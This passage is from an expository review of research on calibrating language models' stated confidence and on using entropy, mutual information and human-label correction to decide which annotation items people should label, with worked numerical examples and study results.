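Several groups have tried to make models' confidence informative again by training them to state better scores. They first have to choose whether a score should predict human agreement or correctness. On the dog item, the right score for "neutral" is 60% if it should predict agreement, but it could be close to 100% if it should predict correctness and an answer key lists "neutral" as correct.

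In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to express confidence that reflects how much human raters agree. The models detect sarcasm, offensive language and positive or negative sentiment. For each text, they write a label, a rationale and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches all three, with more weight on the label when raters agreed and on the rationale when they did not. Reinforcement learning then rewards good rationales and confidence scores close to the raters' split. If three of five raters call a post offensive, "offensive" with 60% confidence earns the full point for confidence, and 100% confidence earns 0.6.

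Before training, the models' probabilities were off by an average of 31 percentage points. Fine-tuning on majority labels alone reduced this to 22–25 points, and adding a reward for accuracy made little difference. Fine-tuning that included rationales and confidence scores reduced it to 15 or 16, and the full method reduced it to 14 or 15. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the models how much raters agreed, before any reinforcement learning on confidence.

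It is less clear how well the models learned which texts divide people. Average agreement on the three datasets was only 75% to 83%, so lowering confidence on every text would also reduce the error. Lu and colleagues report correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 after training, but these compare the probabilities of a particular label. A model can score well on that measure by predicting the majority label, so these figures aren't comparable with the much lower correlations between model entropy and rater entropy. They also trained a model on sarcasm and tested it on offensive language. The training seems mostly to have lowered the model's confidence, since its average error fell from 27 to 23 points but its correlation with the raters also fell, from 0.58 to 0.53.

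Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely its answers were to be wrong. They sampled several answers to each question from the model and calculated a type of entropy from how much the answers differed in meaning. They then used questions with known answers to convert this entropy into a probability that the model was wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about its uncertainty and then stated a probability, and they rewarded it for being close to the calculated one.

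On trivia and search questions, calibration error fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, calibration error fell from 32.2% to 3.2% and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. The trained model needs only one written estimate per answer, whereas the original entropy score requires repeated sampling.

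For comparison, Jenane and colleagues trained another copy on whether each answer was right. On the trivia and search questions, its calibration error was higher (15.7%), but its AUROC was slightly better (0.83). Its calibration error was also higher on mathematics (33.3%). Like a semantic entropy probe, a model trained on an entropy target will tend to miss errors it repeats in every sample.

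## Using entropy to decide which items people should label

Using predictive entropy to choose which labels people check can save work, even though it misses some errors. Suppose a panel of models has labelled a dataset and people have time to check half of it. The error rates in Ba and colleagues' tests imply that checking the half with the higher predictive entropy would catch about 83% of the panel's errors on MMLU's exam questions and 67% on Chatbot Arena's human preferences, compared with 50% for a random half.

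Each item in those benchmarks has one reference label. When people disagree, another label can be much less useful. If a model gives 60% to neutral and 40% to entailment on the dog item, and people split the same way, asking one more rater costs money and adds almost no information. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that methods for choosing which items to label next often assume each item has a single true label.

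If entropy measured a model's own uncertainty, having people label high-entropy items should remove the most error per label. To test this, researchers can compare the error removed by labeling equal numbers of items chosen by entropy, by other scores and at random.

### Counting a prediction as labels

Lail made this comparison with an LLM judge that writes a prediction of how a pool of experts will split. The method treats the prediction as a certain number of real labels, called the trust. With a trust of 5, a prediction of 60% neutral and 40% entailment counts as three neutral labels and two entailment labels. The method then adds the real labels to these counts, and the totals become the parameters of the Beta distribution described earlier. If there are more than two possible labels, the method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta.

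A regression estimates the trust for each item, which determines how much the prediction counts but doesn't change the prediction. Its inputs are how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels the item already has, and how similar the item is to labelled ones. The regression is fitted to find the trust values that make the labels already collected most probable.

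Mutual information then gives the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Here are three items, all with a trust of 5. The last column uses Lail's formula to estimate the squared error that one more label should remove, $(1-\sum_j m_j^2)/(N+1)^2$, where $N$ is the total count and $m_j$ is label $j$'s share of it.

| Judge's prediction | Labels in hand | Total entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Error removed by one label |
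|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | None | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.0133 |
| 60/40 | Ten, split 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.0019 |
| 80/20 | None | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.0089 |

If we rank by entropy, experts would label the second item before the third, even though a label on the third should remove almost five times as much error. The two unlabelled items come in the same order under either ranking, and in general the rankings nearly agree when all items have the same total count.

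In simulations that followed the method's own assumptions, Lail varied only how many labels each item already had. Ranking items by entropy then missed about a third of the error reduction possible with the same number of new labels, but it missed none when all the items started with equal counts.

### Dice with known odds

To check the estimates against exact answers, Lail used 500 three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Some descriptions gave no information, some said only that the die was weighted, and others gave the direction of the bias or stronger information. Up to ten actual rolls per die served as labels.

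The entropy of a die's true odds plays the part of disagreement among experts. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true odds, which runs from 0 to 2. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic part | 0.08 | 0.66 |

So each estimate tracked its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other. As Lail revealed more rolls, the average epistemic estimate fell by almost three quarters, while the aleatoric estimate hardly changed.

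However, the regression used a label for which of the four kinds of description each die had. This label comes close to indicating how much the judge could have learned, and few real datasets include one. Total entropy also tracked error fairly well, at 0.57, because this judge predicted even odds when it had no information. Lail writes that adding the rolls by formula beat showing them to the judge and letting it revise its prediction, but the reported errors are almost the same (0.262 and 0.258).

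The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its error. Confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally wrong (0.53 and 0.54). With the most informative descriptions, the error was almost zero and confidence averaged 15. When the description gave no information, the judge may have been confident that even odds were the best available guess, which would be reasonable but does not show how close the guess was to the truth. Overall, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, and choosing the low-confidence dice for more rolls was no better than choosing at random.

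### Entailment items with 100 votes

The second test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes. Lail drew labels from half of each item's votes and used the other half to measure error. Lail started each item with zero to ten labels.

The judge's predictions were off by 0.458 on average, about three times the 0.158 difference between two halves of the same item's votes. Its stated confidence averaged 90. Error correlated only weakly with confidence (−0.13) and with the entropy of the prediction (0.11).

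Each rule then chose a tenth of the items (311) to receive more labels. The table gives the total error these labels removed.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest mutual information | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Highest expected squared error | 12.1 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
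| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels in hand | 6.9 |

Choosing items by entropy did no better than choosing them at random. Mutual information removed 83% more error than entropy, but choosing the items with the fewest labels, which requires no model, did about as well as mutual information. The difference between mutual information and fewest labels was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1.

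The two methods tied because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equal to about five labels, so the ranking by mutual information depended mostly on how many labels an item already had. The experiment therefore confirms that a label helps more on an item with few labels, as one would expect of any average, but it does not show that the method can find items on which a judge's own uncertainty is high. On a new dataset with no labels, equal weights would make the method's ranking nearly the same as a ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance here.

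The 83% also makes the lead over entropy look more certain than it is. Lail's planned comparison tested the expected value of one more label and was inconclusive (an advantage of 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4). The 15.0 comes from an exploratory comparison of several rules and is only 0.05 per chosen item on a scale from 0 to 2. With smaller budgets, the comparison with entropy was inconclusive.

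Lail works for Composo, which sells automated quality scoring of AI outputs, according to EWOR's company profile, *Composo*. The company has an interest in judges that need fewer expert labels. But Lail reports the tie in the abstract and has published the code and data.

### Do other scores choose better than chance?

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) used a model's confidence to choose which texts people should annotate. The method needed over 25% fewer human annotations in studies of politeness, stance and bias. It also uses the model's labels for the remaining texts, so the choice of texts may account for only part of the reduction.

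*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared ways of choosing texts for people to label across 37 annotation tasks and 18 models. The researchers chose texts at random, by lowest stated confidence, or with a small model trained to predict annotation errors. They then measured how often a statistical analysis of the labels reached the wrong conclusion, for example about whether two groups of texts differ. The choice of texts made only a minor difference, and how the researchers used the human labels afterwards mattered more.

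Ranking by epistemic uncertainty can fail too. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained a small emotion classifier on GoEmotions, adding 500 comments in each of 20 rounds. They report that choosing comments by mutual information caused problems with class balance, because some of the 28 emotion labels are much rarer than others. Scoring each comment separately doesn't account for what the whole selection contains.

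A more promising idea is to compare a model's uncertainty with people's. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) developed a method of this kind that reduced the number of annotations by at least 24% on average across several datasets. Such a comparison would rightly skip the dog item when the model matches the raters, but estimating the raters' uncertainty already requires labels.

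### Correcting a regression with a few human labels

People often label texts to answer a question about a whole collection, such as whether partisan news outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones. Wang and Li tested whether the probabilities a model writes out help answer such questions better than its top label alone. They used three models and three datasets, covering opinion in news sentences, hate speech on different platforms, and types of protest by year and region. For each dataset, they estimated regression coefficients, which here measure how much groups differ in how often people choose a category.

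People's labels were available for only a sample of the texts. The correction gives every text a value that combines the model's prediction with the human label, if there is one:

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{S}{\pi}(Y - g)$$

Here $g$ is the predicted value for a category, $Y$ is 1 if people chose that category and 0 if not, $S$ is 1 if the text is in the human sample and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the chance that the text enters the sample.

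Suppose people would label a sentence opinion, the model gives that label 70%, and each sentence has a one in ten chance of going to people for labeling. The sentence's value is 0.7 if it isn't sent and 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.7 if it is. Weighted by those chances, the average is exactly 1, the value people would give it. If the model had given the label only 20%, the two values would be 0.2 and 8.2, still averaging 1.

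The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the human labels remove the bias on average, whatever the model predicted. Better predictions make the values vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate.

Wang and Li applied the correction in two ways. The first, based on prediction-powered inference, uses the model's probability directly as $g$. With this method, keeping the full probabilities instead of the top label reduced the typical error of the coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8%. The second, design-based supervised learning, uses the human sample to learn how to predict people's labels from the model's output, and the reduction was 0.6% to 4.1%. Full probabilities helped in all nine combinations of model and dataset under both methods, but in only five of the nine without correction.

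The smaller range is probably the better estimate of how much information the probabilities add. In a simulation, Wang and Li replaced each top label with a fixed vector that gave it 70% and the other two labels 15% each, so the probabilities contained no information beyond the label. Under the second method, the advantage disappeared, as expected. Under the first, the error was still about 14% lower than with the plain labels. Part of the gain of up to 20.8% may therefore come from using less extreme numbers, which reduce the error from each wrong prediction.

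Using full probabilities reduced human work modestly. With small samples, it let the second method use 6% to 12% fewer judgments for the news sentences and 7% to 11% fewer labelled protest events. For hate speech, the reduction was 5.7% with Sonnet 5, 1.5% with Qwen3-32B and zero with Luna. With 135 labelled comments or fewer, Luna's probabilities did slightly worse than its top labels.

Correction can also increase error, because it adds noise when the human sample is small. For the protest events, uncorrected probabilities had a lower error than the second method for all three models (for example, 3.46 against 4.09 percentage points for Sonnet 5). But the bias in an uncorrected estimate does not shrink as people label more texts, and measuring it requires human labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, uncorrected analyses found a difference where there was none in 30% to 38% of cases,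 when the intended rate was 5%. One correction method reduced the rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it missed more real differences.

Wang and Li chose the human sample at random within groups such as platforms, so they didn't test whether people should label the uncertain texts.

### Why some labels should go to low-entropy items

Because the correction divides by $\pi$, every text needs some chance of entering the human sample. If people label only the 10% of texts with the highest entropy, the rest have no chance of being sampled, so the model's confident errors stay in the data and nobody can estimate how many there are.

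An evaluator can instead give uncertain items a higher chance of being labeled by people. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that, for estimating an average, the best chance for each item is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. The evaluator has to guess that size from an uncertainty score, and a bad guess can greatly increase the variance of the estimate. If the model's label is off by 1, an item with chance $\pi$ of being labeled contributes $1/\pi - 1$ to the variance, before averaging over items. That is 9 if every item has a 10% chance, but 99 if the model's high confidence has lowered this item's chance to 1%.

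This happened in a test on survey data about a presidential candidate. With a model trained on little data, sampling by uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than uniform sampling with the same number of labels. Li, Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the two methods, using an initial batch of labels to estimate the model's errors and choose how far to move from uncertainty-based towards uniform sampling. On three text annotation tasks using GPT-4o's stated confidence, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone.

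### A check before relying on entropy

An evaluator can run a small version of Lail's comparison before deciding how to spend a labelling budget:

1. Draw 100 items at random, whatever their entropy, and have ten people label each one under the same instructions as the model.
2. Split each item's labels at random into two sets of five. The first set stands in for labels the evaluator might buy, and the second for the truth.
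3. Measure the squared distance from the second set's split to the model's prediction, and then to the first set's split. The difference is the error that buying labels would remove.
4. Add up this difference over the items with the highest entropy, as many as the budget allows. Compare the total with the average for random selections of the same size.
5. Repeat with other random splits and resampled items to see how much the result varies.

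For example, suppose a model gives a comment a 10% chance of being offensive. Four of the first five raters call it offensive, and so do three of the second five. The squared distance from the second group's rate is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 for the model and (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for the first group's labels, so buying the first group's labels reduces the squared distance by 0.21. The second group's rate is only a rough estimate of the truth, but its chance variation adds the same amount to both distances on average, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

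Suppose the 100 comments are of three kinds, and the evaluator can have people label only 20 of them. The table shows what the check would find on average.

| Comments | Model's share "offensive" | People's true share | Model's squared error | Squared error of five labels | Error removed per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 contested | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| 20 confident errors | 10% | 70% | 0.360 | 0.042 | 0.318 |
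| 60 easy | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Entropy selects the 20 contested comments. The model was already right about those, so replacing its predictions with five votes each raises the total error by 1.0. Labeling a random 20 would include about four confident errors and lower the total by 0.86. Labeling all 20 confident errors, the best possible choice, would lower it by 6.36.

Yet the model's entropy has a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the true disagreement on these comments, far above the correlations of about 0.2 in the studies of emotions and entailment. An evaluator who checked only that correlation would have approved entropy for this job. Entropy would work very well for finding comments that divide people, because people are evenly split on all 20 comments it selects.

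Choosing by entropy can also do better than random selection. Suppose people call the first 20 comments offensive 95% of the time, while the model still gives 50%. Choosing by entropy now removes 3.86, compared with 1.83 for random selection. The entropies are the same as before, so only the human labels distinguish the two cases.

A sample of 100 can reveal differences as large as these, but not small ones. If the result is unclear, choosing some items uniformly at random limits the damage from a poor score.

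Some evaluators need one correct label per item rather than the split in people's labels. They can count wrong labels in step 3 instead of squared distances, and use the same sample to set a threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that uses held-out human labels to choose how uncertain a judge may be before it abstains, so that errors among its verdicts stay below a chosen limit. A judge that is too uncertain first searches the web, then flags the item for human review if that doesn't help. But a suitable threshold may not exist. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 7.7% of the zero-entropy answers were wrong, so no entropy threshold could have met a limit of 5%.
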